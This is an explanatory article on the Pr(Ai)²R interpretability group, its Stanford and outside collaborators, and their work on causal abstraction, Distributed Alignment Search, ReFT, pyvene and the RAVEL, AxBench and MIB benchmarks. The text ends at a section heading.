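# The Pr(Ai)²R Group's collaborators at Stanford and beyond

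## Who are the group's collaborators, and how did they come to work together?

The Pr(Ai)²R Group (Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group) is a small non-profit that Atticus Geiger started in October 2023, in the last months of a doctorate in linguistics at Stanford University. The group applies the theory of causality to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal computations that produce it. Most of its best-known papers have Stanford coauthors, several of whom taught Geiger or studied under the same professor.

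In a CV that was online in April 2024, Geiger describes the group as a remote organisation that offers research internships to students in different countries, and lists himself as its principal investigator. The funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose areas of concern include advanced AI. It recommended $737,000 over two years for interpretability research led by Geiger, open-source course materials on mechanistic interpretability, and a mentorship programme. Geiger dates the grant from 2023 to 2025 in his CV.

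### From an honours thesis to a research group

Geiger arrived at Stanford as an undergraduate in 2015. As a research intern in the summer of 2017, he worked with Lauri Karttunen and Ignacio Cases on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The next summer he began an honours project on the same task, advised by Karttunen, the linguist Christopher Potts and the philosopher Thomas Icard. He used logic to generate artificial sentence pairs, so that the right answer to each was certain, and designed a neural network for the task. The thesis, *Can Natural Language Inference Models Perform Natural Logic Reasoning?*, won Stanford's Firestone Medal in 2019. Geiger's first paper with Potts, from 2018, was part of the same research.

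A network can answer such questions correctly without reasoning as a logician would hope, and test scores alone can't show whether it reasons that way. Geiger's doctoral work examined the network's internal workings. By the spring of 2020 he was lecturing in Stanford's graduate logic seminar on causal abstraction, the theory behind most of the later collaboration. His first paper on it with both Potts and Icard followed in 2021. In his 2023 dissertation, *Uncovering and inducing interpretable causal structure in deep learning models*, Geiger argued that causal abstraction supplies the mathematical foundations for explanations that people can understand and that are faithful to the network's low-level workings. Potts and Icard jointly supervised the dissertation, and Noah Goodman, a psychologist and computer scientist whom Geiger's CV names as a mentor, sat on the committee.

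Most of the others are connected through Potts. In *Group*, Potts lists Geiger among his doctoral graduates for 2023 and Zhengxuan Wu for 2026, with the computer scientist Chris Manning as Wu's co-chair. Wu had already written a master's thesis with Potts in 2022, and Icard chaired Wu's oral examination, according to Stanford's *Thomas Icard*. Aryaman Arora, who began a doctorate in September 2023, a month before the group started, names Potts and Dan Jurafsky as advisers. Amir Zur wrote an undergraduate honours thesis with Potts in 2023 and then joined Geiger's group.

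Jing Huang's advisers are probably Potts and the Stanford computer scientist Diyi Yang, though the evidence is indirect. Huang led a 2024 paper about how language models memorise text, and in *Papers* Potts marks himself and Yang as equal contributors in the last two places, which usually go to supervisors.

These collaborators were working together well before the group existed. In October 2022, Geiger, Wu, Goodman, Icard, Potts and two others published a post about causal abstraction on the Stanford AI Lab's blog. The grant a year later let Geiger take on his own students, and his Stanford coauthors kept working with him.

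### The eight recurring coauthors

Two regular partners came from outside this circle. Mor Geva studies how large language models work internally and held postdoctoral posts at Google DeepMind and the Allen Institute for AI, according to the Tel Aviv University staff page *Dr. Mor Geva*. A second staff page there, *Dr. Mor Pipek*, lists the same researcher under another surname and dates the university appointment to 2023. Aaron Mueller works on natural language processing and machine learning at Boston University. Both began working with the group through benchmarks, shared tests for comparing methods. There seems to be no public account of how Geiger first met either of them.

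The partnership with Geva, at least, has lasted. ML Anthology's page *Geiger, Atticus* lists *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), by Yoav Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, as an ICLR 2026 paper. The ACL Anthology's author page *Mor Geva* lists another 2026 paper, written with Or David Shafran and Geiger.

Years for first papers are years of publication. A date in brackets after a post is the latest for which there is documentation.

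| Coauthor | Field | Tie to Geiger | First joint paper | Latest documented post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher Potts | Linguistics, natural language processing | Honours and doctoral adviser | *Stress-testing neural models of natural language inference with multiply-quantified sentences* (2018) | Professor of linguistics, Stanford; co-founder of Bigspin (September 2026) |
| Thomas Icard | Philosophy, logic, causal reasoning | Honours and doctoral adviser | *Causal abstractions of neural networks* (2021) | Clarence Irving Lewis Professor of Philosophy, Stanford (2025–26) |
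| Noah Goodman | Psychology, computer science | Mentor and committee member | *Inducing causal structure for interpretable neural networks* (2022) | Associate professor, Stanford (April 2026); co-founder of humans& (January 2026) |
| Zhengxuan Wu | Computer science, interpretability | Fellow student of Potts | *DynaSent* and *Dynabench* (both 2021) | Google DeepMind (2026) |
| Aryaman Arora | Computer science, interpretability | Fellow student of Potts | *A reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" arguments* (2024) | Doctoral student, Stanford (May 2025) |
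| Jing Huang | Interpretability of language models | Stanford colleague, probably also a student of Potts | *Rigorously assessing natural language explanations of neurons* (2023) | Course instructor, Stanford (spring 2026) |
| Aaron Mueller | Natural language processing, machine learning | Outside partner | The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) | Assistant professor of computer science, Boston University (undated) |
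| Mor Geva | Natural language processing, interpretability | Outside partner | *RAVEL* (2024) | Senior lecturer in computer science, Tel Aviv University (January 2026) |

Wu recently moved to Google DeepMind to work on interpretability, and Potts and Goodman have gone into business while keeping their university positions. Potts's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists only the Stanford professorship as employment, but The TWIML AI Podcast's *Do AI Tokenomics Matter More Than Model Benchmarks?* (2026) introduces Potts as a co-founder of Bigspin as well. Potts has written for the company's blog since August 2025, mostly about evaluating and improving AI systems, and sometimes with Moritz Sudhof, another former honours student.

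Goodman is one of the five founders of humans&, a San Francisco AI lab. Johnivan (2026) reported in *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers* that the lab raised $480 million in seed funding at a valuation of about $4.48 billion. An April 2026 copy of Stanford HAI's *Noah Goodman* still lists him as an associate professor. Arora's website has no news after May 2025, but a May 2026 paper with Potts and Jurafsky suggests that Arora has stayed at Stanford.

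### Where the group stands now

Geiger now works at Goodfire, a research company that uses interpretability to understand and design AI systems. The earliest record of Geiger there is from autumn 2025, when Geiger and two other Goodfire researchers gave guest lectures in Surya Ganguli's interpretability course at Stanford. Geiger's lecture covered causal methods, and Goodfire's post *Stanford Guest Lectures*, dated 11 December 2025, includes a recording of it.

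After that the evidence conflicts. A January 2026 copy of Geiger's personal website still listed Geiger as principal investigator of the Pr(Ai)²R Group, and in July 2026 the AI safety organisation FAR.AI still gave the group as Geiger's affiliation on its page *Atticus Geiger*. But two papers from May 2026, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), list Goodfire as Geiger's only affiliation. The papers deserve more weight, because authors normally write their affiliations for each new paper, while a web page can go years without an update.

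Neither Geiger nor Goodfire appears to have published a starting date, and there seems to be no public statement on whether the group has closed. The two-year grant ended in 2025, close to Geiger's first appearance for Goodfire. The group may have stopped operating as a separate organisation around then, but this is an inference from dates and affiliations.

The collaboration continues. In spring 2026 Stanford offered a course on mechanistic interpretability for the first time, taught by Icard, Geiger, Zur and Huang, with Potts among the guest lecturers. It drew more than 200 applications. Icard and Geiger are also equal senior authors on *Bucketing the Good Apples*, whose joint first author Li Puyin is one of Icard's advisees.

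### Causal abstraction, the idea they share

A language model turns its input into an answer through billions of arithmetic operations. To understand it, people would like a much shorter account, in which the model works out one thing, then another, then answers. Causal abstraction is a standard for judging whether such an account is true of the network. The account meets the standard when, expressed as a simple causal model, it correctly predicts what happens to the network under matching interventions.

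Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this exact. A causal model, in their definition, is a set of variables with a rule for each that computes its value from the values of others. To intervene is to override a rule, most simply by fixing a variable at some chosen value and letting everything downstream run on. Let L be the network and H the simple model. Let τ translate states of the network into states of the simple model, and let ω translate interventions on L into interventions on H. The simple model is then an exact transformation of the network, a very general form of abstraction, if for every intervention *i* that ω covers:

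τ(Run(L after *i*)) = Run(H after ω(*i*))

Intervening on the network and translating the outcome has to give the same result as translating the intervention first and running the simple model.

Their example is a toy network with four inputs, two rows of four hidden units and one output. The matching simple model is a circuit that checks whether the first two inputs are equal, whether the last two are equal, and whether those two results agree. In the network's first hidden row, one unit computes the first input minus the second, another computes the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with zero. If the inputs are equal, both units are zero; otherwise exactly one is positive. Checking whether the two units are equal therefore recovers the circuit's first variable. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to the second hidden row, but an abstraction may omit such detail as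 long as its causal predictions are still correct.

Nobody can check every intervention on a large network, so researchers rely on one type, the interchange intervention. They run the network on one input while setting part of its internal state to the value it takes on another input. Many researchers call this activation patching.

Suppose a network has learned to add three numbers, and the proposed simple model first computes S, the sum of the first two, and then adds the third. S is 3 for the input 1+2+3 and 9 for 4+5+6. If the simple model runs on 1+2+3 but uses S from 4+5+6, its answer changes from 6 to 9+3 = 12. To test whether the network behaves the same way, a researcher runs it on 4+5+6 and records the values in the part of its internal state that supposedly holds S. The researcher then runs the network on 1+2+3, overwrites that part with the recorded values and lets the computation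 finish. An answer of 12 supports the hypothesis. An answer of 6 means the swap had no effect, and 15 would suggest that the chosen part already holds the complete sum.

One successful swap proves little, because another hypothesis may predict the same result. If the network instead adds the last two numbers first, and the chosen part holds that sum, the swap gives 1+11, which is also 12, because each number in 4+5+6 is three more than its counterpart in 1+2+3. Taking the values from 4+5+9 separates the two hypotheses, because the original still predicts 12 while the other predicts 1+14 = 15.

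Researchers therefore run many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the simple model's prediction. When the simple model has several intermediate variables, Li and colleagues count a pair of inputs as a success only if the prediction holds for every variable.

Feucht and colleagues applied the test to real addition in Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model, with questions such as which month comes six months after August. For example, they took the month from "six months after October" and put it into "two months after April", which should change the answer to December. Just before one processing step in layer 18 of the model, swaps of the month or of the number of months succeeded more than 95% of the time. Just after it, IIA for the month fell by about 80 points, while IIA for the answer reached 100%.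 The model evidently combines its two inputs at that step. When the researchers transferred the internal state for "6+8=" into questions about months, the model tended to answer February, which is month 14 if counting continues past December. It apparently does ordinary addition and then converts the total into a month.

Scores in the middle of the range are harder to interpret, because a hypothesis that is missing a variable can look like a roughly correct one with some noise. Li and colleagues trained a small language model, GPT-2-small, to evaluate the formula "(A and B) or C", which it did with 99.7% accuracy. They then tested whether one early location in the network held the final answer, and IIA was about 0.78. Next, they sorted the inputs into groups within which nearly all swaps worked. The largest group consisted mainly of inputs on which "A and B" is false, which is about three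 quarters of all cases when each statement is true half the time. On those inputs the whole formula reduces to C, so a location that tracks only C gives the same results as one that holds the answer. The missing variable was "A and B". When Li and colleagues added it to the simple model and repeated the procedure, they recovered the full formula.

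## How was the work divided between the group and Stanford?

None of the collaborators seems to have published an account of who did what. Their papers suggest that Geiger and Icard led the theory, Geiger and Wu developed the main experimental method together, and Stanford students then led the software and its applications. Meanwhile, Geiger supervised more and more projects with other partners.

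Most of this section is inference. In machine learning papers, the person who did the most work is usually listed first and supervisors last, while asterisks mark equal contributions. The corresponding author answers questions about the paper, and whoever hosts the code usually maintains it. Some papers also state what each author contributed, but the two most important ones here do not. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges readers, reviewers and a funder, and *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges only funders.

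A paper's listed affiliations can mislead about where the work was done. The second of those papers introduced Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) in March 2023, seven months before the group started. Its current version lists the group beside Stanford, so someone evidently added the name in a revision. DAS and its first large extension, from May 2023, both come from Geiger's time as a Stanford doctoral student.

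### The theory paper

In January 2023, Geiger, Potts and Icard, all at Stanford, completed *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation* and submitted it to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. When the journal published it in May 2025, the paper had a new title and eleven authors. Geiger, Amir Zur, Maheep Chaudhary and Sonakshi Chauhan listed the group as their affiliation. The other seven, Duligur Ibeling, Huang, Arora, Wu, Goodman, Potts and Icard, listed Stanford.

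Geiger is listed first and Icard last, and they are the two corresponding authors, so they probably led the work. Ibeling is listed second, which suggests a large contribution, but there seems to be no record of which parts Ibeling or the other seven newcomers wrote.

The 2023 version already covered explanations with several intermediate variables, models with feedback loops, and approximate matches. Geiger, Potts and Icard also proved that three operations are enough to turn a detailed model into an abstract one: dropping variables, merging variables, and merging the values of a variable. But they assumed that each variable in the abstract model had its own separate set of neurons. Networks often spread a concept over many neurons that each help encode other concepts too, so overwriting those neurons changes all of the concepts at once.

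The journal version removes this limitation with a more general kind of intervention. In a model where X is a digit and Y is true when X is greater than 5, a hard intervention fixes Y at one value, such as true. A soft intervention gives Y a new rule, such as "true when X is at most 5". Geiger and colleagues use the term "interventional" for an intervention that transforms the existing rule, for instance by reversing its output. Because the result depends on the old rule, an interventional can change one aspect of a variable without changing the rest.

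Allowing arbitrary transformations would be too permissive, since many don't isolate any meaningful part of the model. Geiger and colleagues therefore single out families of interventionals that share two properties with hard interventions. The order of two interventionals doesn't matter when they act on different things, and the later one overrides the earlier when they act on the same thing. Reversing an answer lacks the second property, because doing it twice restores the original.

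Replacing digits in a number meets both conditions. Setting the tens digit of 427 to 9 and the units digit to 1 gives 491 in either order, and setting the tens digit again overrides the 9. Each digit therefore behaves like a separate variable, although the model contains only the whole number. Geiger and colleagues call a family of interventions like this an intervention algebra, which is mathematically equivalent to hard interventions on a new set of variables.

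Directions in a network's internal state can work the same way as those digits, so the theory now covers DAS. It also covers steering and, with a qualification, sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE exactly redescribes a network's internal state only if it reconstructs that state perfectly, and in practice none does. Steering can push a network into states that no real input produces, so it may show how to control the network without showing how the network reasons.

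Several of the newcomers had worked on methods that the longer paper brings into the theory, including Wu on DAS and Wu and Arora on steering. That may be why the author list grew, but this is a guess.

### Distributed Alignment Search

Geiger and Wu are marked as equal contributors to DAS, and Potts, Icard and Goodman are listed after them. Geiger and colleagues explain the method with a tiny network that computes "A and B". The network represents true as 1 and false as 0, rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, adds the resulting numbers, and outputs true if the sum is above 1.8. The sum exceeds 1.8 only when both inputs are true, so the network is always right.

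A simple test rules out the obvious hypothesis that the first hidden unit holds A and the second holds B. A researcher can run the network on "false, true" while setting the first unit to its value for "true, true". The simple model predicts true, because A and B are now both true. In the network, the first unit goes from −0.34 to 0.60 and the second stays at 0.94. Their sum, 1.54, is too low for the network to answer true, so it answers false.

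The network does keep A and B apart, but along tilted axes. Undoing the tilt before the swap gives the right answer:

1. Record the hidden state for each input. It is (−0.34, 0.94) for "false, true" and (0.60, 1.28) for "true, true".
2. Rotate both states back by 20 degrees, which gives (0, 1) and (1, 1).
3. Copy the first coordinate of the second state into the first state, which becomes (1, 1).
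4. Rotate the result forward again, to (0.60, 1.28), and let the network finish. The sum is 1.88, so it answers true.

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns it. The researcher chooses a simple model, a place in the network and the number of directions each variable may occupy. An optimiser then performs many swaps, compares the network's outputs with the simple model's predictions, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch, leaving the network unchanged.

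For a single variable, let R contain the rows of the rotation that pick out the chosen directions. If h_b is the state for the original input and h_s the state for the other input, the swap produces:

h_b + Rᵀ(R h_s − R h_b)

R extracts the chosen coordinates of both states, subtraction gives the difference between them, and Rᵀ writes that difference back into the original state.

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that had learned the equality task from the previous section's toy example, which is to tell whether two pairs match, meaning that both pairs have equal members or neither does. DAS found directions for the two equality checks with an IIA of up to 100%, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 60%.

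DAS also reached 100% IIA on BERT, an early language model, after training on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. The hypothesis was that BERT represents whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal". But the directions that seemed to represent this relation could be split into parts that identified the individual words, with an IIA of 97–98%. BERT was apparently storing the two words and had not yet computed their relation. The same check on the equality network gave about 51%, roughly chance, which suggests that the equality network had computed the relation. So even a perfect IIA can leave it unclear what a network represents.

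Open Philanthropy, Meta AI, Amazon and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI funded DAS. The 2025 theory paper credits only a grant from Open Philanthropy, although seven of its eleven authors were at Stanford. This is probably the grant that launched the group, but the acknowledgement doesn't identify it.

### Scaling up to Alpaca

DAS still required researchers to choose how many directions each variable occupies. A state with 1,024 dimensions allows 1,024 choices, too many to try one by one. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) solved this in *Interpretability at Scale* with Boundless DAS, which learns the number of directions as well as the rotation. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1, and training gradually sharpens the weights until every coordinate is either included or excluded. Wu and Geiger are again equal contributors, this time with Wu first, and all five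 authors list Stanford as an affiliation.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it whether an amount lay between two prices, for example whether $3.50 is between $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They then compared four simple models, each of which would solve the task perfectly.

| What the simple model computes on the way to its answer | Highest IIA | Approximate IIA with a random rotation |
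|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 90% | 50% |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | 50% |
| The midpoint between the limits | 70% | 60% |
| The two limits, as a single range | 72% | 60% |

The first two hypotheses beat a random rotation by 36 to 40 percentage points, and the others by only 10 to 12. Alpaca therefore seems to compare the amount with each limit separately. Each variable needed only about 5–10% of the available dimensions.

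The result also held under new conditions. A rotation that Wu and colleagues trained on one price range reached 95% on another. IIA was 83% both when they put irrelevant text before the question and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

Those extra tests matter because a powerful search can find patterns by accident. On a model of the same design with random weights, which couldn't do the task, Boundless DAS still reached an IIA of 69% in places, though always giving the most common answer would score 66%. When Wu and colleagues repeated their robustness tests on the random model, its IIA fell to zero.

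### Stanford takes over the software

Once the group existed, Stanford students led work on the main tools. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) introduced a free Python library for intervening on neural networks. Geiger is the second of eight authors and the only one from the group.

The code suggests the same division. The original DAS experiments are in Geiger's personal repository, while pyvene is under the Stanford NLP Group's account. Pyvene includes ready-made versions of DAS and Boundless DAS, and the Alpaca paper now directs readers to it.

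Pyvene made complicated experiments much shorter. Wu and colleagues used it to reproduce a well-known study of where GPT2-XL stores facts in about 20 lines of code. They also looked for where another model, Pythia-6.9B, represents gender when it chooses between "he" and "she". A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads internal states, was 100% accurate almost everywhere, but DAS succeeded in far fewer places. Evidently, parts of a model can contain information that they don't use for the task.

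ReFT, short for representation finetuning, turned the same interventions into a cheap way of adapting models. Ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and the popular method LoRA saves memory by learning a compact set of changes to them. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *ReFT*, left the weights alone and learned to edit the model's internal states. Their main version, LoReFT, changes one term in the formula for DAS:

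h + Rᵀ(W h + b − R h)

DAS takes the new coordinates from a second input, while LoReFT calculates them from the current state h, using a matrix W and a vector b that it learns together with R. LoReFT is meant to improve the model's answers rather than to test a hypothesis about the model, as DAS does.

On eight tests of commonsense reasoning, LoReFT raised LLaMA-7B's average score to 80.2%, compared with 74.7% for LoRA and 78.1% for DoRA, a refinement of LoRA. It trained parameters equal to 0.031% of the model's size, compared with 0.826% for LoRA. Across all their experiments, Wu and colleagues report that LoReFT trained 15 to 65 times fewer parameters than LoRA. They claim state-of-the-art results in commonsense reasoning, instruction following and language understanding, but not in arithmetic. The results date from 2024, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. The scores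 for the rival methods came from earlier work.

Wu and Arora contributed equally to ReFT. Geiger is the fourth of seven authors and again the only one from the group. The code belongs to Stanford NLP, and Wu and colleagues ask readers on the project's web page to cite the preprint as a Stanford manuscript. Geiger's main contribution may well have been DAS, which ReFT builds on directly, though no published statement confirms this.

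### How often they wrote together

ML Anthology indexes 20 of Geiger's papers. Potts coauthored five of the six from 2021 to 2023 and five of the 14 from 2024 to 2026. The index leaves out the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), where Potts and Geiger often publish, so the lower share may not mean that they worked together less.

The CVs of Potts and Wu list ten missing papers, including pyvene and the benchmark RAVEL, and Geva's ACL page lists one more, the 2026 paper with Shafran. The table excludes preprints and dates papers by publication year.

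| Year | Papers in the index | With Potts | Papers after additions | With Potts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2022 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2023 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 2025 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 2026 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Potts's share is now 11 of the 12 papers from the first three years and nine of the 19 since, a smaller decline than the index shows. The decline began while the partnership was still growing. Geiger and Potts published more papers together in 2024 than in any other year covered here, but Potts's share fell that year because Geiger was also publishing more with other people.

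The corrected count also has biases. Every paper added from Potts's CV has Potts on it, so these additions tend to raise the share. But the CV dates from November 2025, so the zero for 2026 could be too low. Neither problem is likely to reverse the trend. The early share would fall to the later one only if the count had missed about eleven early papers without Potts. Dating papers by when they first went online moves at least four of them back to 2023 and changes the shares to 13 of 16 and seven of 15.

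Zhengxuan Wu co-authored 14 of the 31 papers, all with Potts. Yiwei Wu, first author on *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), is a different person.

Geiger took the senior position of last author on one of the 12 papers from 2021 to 2023 and on at least eight of the 19 since. Potts, his former adviser, is a coauthor on four of those eight.

By then, each side was also doing this kind of research without the other. Chauhan and Geiger's 2024 workshop paper on how GPT-2 Small stores information at punctuation marks has no Stanford author. Geiger has published ten papers without Potts since 2024, and only one of them, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, includes another regular Stanford coauthor, Jing Huang.

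At Stanford, Huang, Junyi Tao, Icard, Diyi Yang and Potts published a 2025 paper on using a language model's internal causal mechanisms to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar kinds of input. Zhengxuan Wu, Arora, Potts and two others continued the work on steering that year. Geiger took part in neither project. Wu and Arora have since written a paper on the circuits inside language models with researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab where Wu became a fellow in 2025. Neither Geiger nor any of their Stanford advisers co-wrote it.

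## What did the collaborators build to compare interpretability methods?

They built three benchmarks: RAVEL in 2024, and AxBench and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025. Researchers could already use DAS, probes and many other methods to look for a concept inside a language model, but they had little evidence about which worked best. Three of RAVEL's five authors and seven of AxBench's eight were from Stanford, but only one of MIB's 23 was.

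Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did poorly on all three. An SAE is a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite a model's internal activations as a few active features out of many. SAEs were among the field's most popular tools, and the results started a dispute that continued into 2026.

### RAVEL: changing one fact at a time

Huang led RAVEL at Stanford with Wu and Potts. Geva joined from Tel Aviv, and Geiger, the only author from the group, was last author. Open Philanthropy and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI funded the work.

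A language model stores many facts about Paris in overlapping sets of neurons. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an interpretability method can change one of those facts without changing the others. Its data cover cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of the 3,552 cities has a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

Suppose a researcher uses a method to find the part of the model's internal state that holds a city's continent. The researcher then runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of", but replaces that part with the same part from a run on "Tokyo is a large city". The model should output "Asia" instead of "Europe". The same swap during "People in Paris speak" should still give "French". If the model outputs "Japanese", the chosen part holds more than the continent.

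Two scores capture this. Cause is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the other entity's value. Iso is the share of swaps that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over all the other attributes. The overall score is their mean:

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

By this definition, a swap with no effect scores about 50%, so a useful method has to score higher. Such a swap's Cause is near zero, but its Iso is near 100% because Huang and colleagues generally kept only questions that the model already answered correctly.

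The table gives the scores on Llama2-7B, an open-weight model. "Masking" learns which individual neurons to swap, and principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most.

| Method | What it learns from | Unseen entities | Unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS | Swaps, for Cause and Iso | 60.1% | 65.6% |
| DAS | Swaps, for Cause only | 56.5% | 57.3% |
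| Multi-task masking | Swaps, for Cause and Iso | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Masking | Swaps, for Cause only | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Adversarial linear probe | Attribute labels | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| SAE | No labels, except to pick features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Swapping the whole state | Nothing | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| PCA | No labels, except to pick features | 39.5% | 39.1% |

Huang and colleagues introduced multi-task DAS. Ordinary DAS trains only on swaps that should change the answer, and the new method also trains on swaps that should leave it unchanged. It scored highest while using about 4% of the available dimensions, but it had an advantage because its training objective is nearly the same as the score used to compare the methods. The test used entities or prompts that it had not seen in training, so it didn't simply memorise the answers.

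The SAE did no better than leaving the model untouched. This may be partly because its imperfect reconstruction of the internal state disturbs facts that the swap was supposed to preserve.

Some facts were hard to separate with any method. Changing a city's country tended to change its language, and latitude and longitude also changed together. The same pairs were a problem for all five supervised methods, which suggests that the model itself links them. Separation improved with depth. For the country feature that multi-task DAS found, Iso rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

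Huang and colleagues tested only one model and looked only at the last token of each entity's name. Different methods could do better on another model, or on facts spread over several tokens.

### AxBench: detecting and steering

Wu and Arora led AxBench as equal contributors, and Geiger was again the only author from the group. Open Philanthropy helped fund it. The benchmark covers steering, or changing a model's output by altering its internal activations while it runs. For example, a researcher might steer a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in whatever it writes.

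In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared interpretability methods on two layers each of Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B, open-weight models from Google. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written descriptions of SAE features. GPT-4o-mini wrote passages that expressed each concept, and most methods could learn from 144 labelled examples per concept.

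In the detection test, a method scores passages for the presence of a concept. The result is an AUROC, the chance that a passage with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. To make the test harder, some passages use a related word in a different sense.

In the steering test, the model follows ten ordinary instructions while a researcher steers it towards the concept. A language model then grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (c), the instruction (i) and fluency (f), and the grades combine as a harmonic mean:

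3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer graded 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A fluent, helpful answer that ignores the concept scores zero. Half of the instructions are used to choose the steering strength, and the other half to compute the final score.

Wu and colleagues also introduced ReFT-r1, a version of ReFT that learns a single direction *w* for each concept, training it both to detect the concept and to make the model produce it. The detection score for an internal state *h* is h·w, with negative values set to zero. During training, ReFT-r1 also multiplies *w* by the average of the highest detection scores in the text and adds the result to the model's states.

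| Method | Detection, average AUROC | Steering, average score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, with labels to pick the feature | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

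Difference-in-means is a very simple method that subtracts the average internal state without the concept from the average state with it, and uses the result as a direction. It still beat SAEs on both tests.

On AxBench, prompting beat every other method at steering, including ReFT-r1. The two were fairly close at layer 10 of the smaller model, at 0.698 and 0.633, but at layer 31 of the larger one, prompting scored 1.072 and ReFT-r1 only 0.401. The results were a setback for steering through internal activations in general, not just for steering with SAEs.

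The detection scores deserve less weight because a high AUROC on this test doesn't require much insight into the model. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, since text from a language model contains statistical giveaways.

Wu and colleagues also acknowledged that the SAE scores partly reflect poor labels. Neuronpedia's automatic descriptions tend to refer to particular words rather than abstract ideas, so a feature may steer well towards something other than its stated concept. For the 2B model, they had to use SAEs that Google had trained on the base version, since none existed for the version that follows instructions.

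### MIB: a test for the whole field

Mueller and Geiger led MIB as equal contributors. Mueller, now at Boston University, was then at Northeastern University and the Technion in Israel. Twelve of the 23 authors were at Northeastern, the Technion, or both. Geiger and Zur were the authors from the Pr(Ai)²R Group. Huang was the only author at Stanford, though the team thanked Potts for feedback. The authors drew on separate grants.

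Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, in *MIB*, divide interpretability methods between two tracks. The first concerns circuits, the subsets of a model's components and connections that perform a task. One task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". A researcher leaves the proposed circuit C running normally and replaces the activity everywhere else with values from a different input. If *m* measures how strongly the model favours the correct answer, N is the full model and ∅ is an empty circuit, then the circuit's faithfulness is:

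(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit favours the correct answer as strongly as the full model does. Researchers measure faithfulness at nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and plot a curve. One of MIB's two scores, CMD, is the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better. On the Mary and John task, random circuits in GPT-2 Small had a CMD of 0.75, and the best of the original methods reached 0.03. Those methods estimate each connection's importance from gradients, which takes much less computation than testing connections one at a time.

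The second track uses interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) to test whether a method can find a specific causal variable. One task has questions like "A box is brown. What color is a box?" with four lettered options. In the simple causal model, the network first computes the position of the right answer and then converts it into a letter. Other variables are the carry in two-digit addition and three city attributes from RAVEL.

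*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists the scores of the original methods. Each cell below gives the average IIA over layers in percent, first for Gemma-2 2B and then for Llama-3.1 8B.

| Variable | DAS | Plain neurons | SAE features | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 75 / 75 | 66 / 68 | 64 / 64 | 48 / 53 |
| City's country | 57 / 58 | 53 / 53 | 49 / 50 | 49 / 47 |
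| City's language | 62 / 63 | 54 / 58 | 53 / 55 | 45 / 47 |
| Carried one | 31 / 54 | 33 / 47 | 32 / 38 | 29 / 35 |
| Position of the answer | 77 / 77 | 63 / 66 | 51 / 58 | 44 / 46 |
| Letter of the answer | 95 / 94 | 84 / 86 | 73 / 80 | 61 / 77 |

DAS led in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and plain neurons beat SAE features in all 12. If each method instead uses its best layer, SAE features beat neurons in three comparisons, all on Gemma and each by a single point. Mueller and colleagues mention only one of these, the continent variable. Such small leads could be noise. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), a later paper that presents a rival to DAS, reports a spread of ±0.9 points across three runs of one of MIB's multiple-choice tests.

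### Was the test fair to SAEs?

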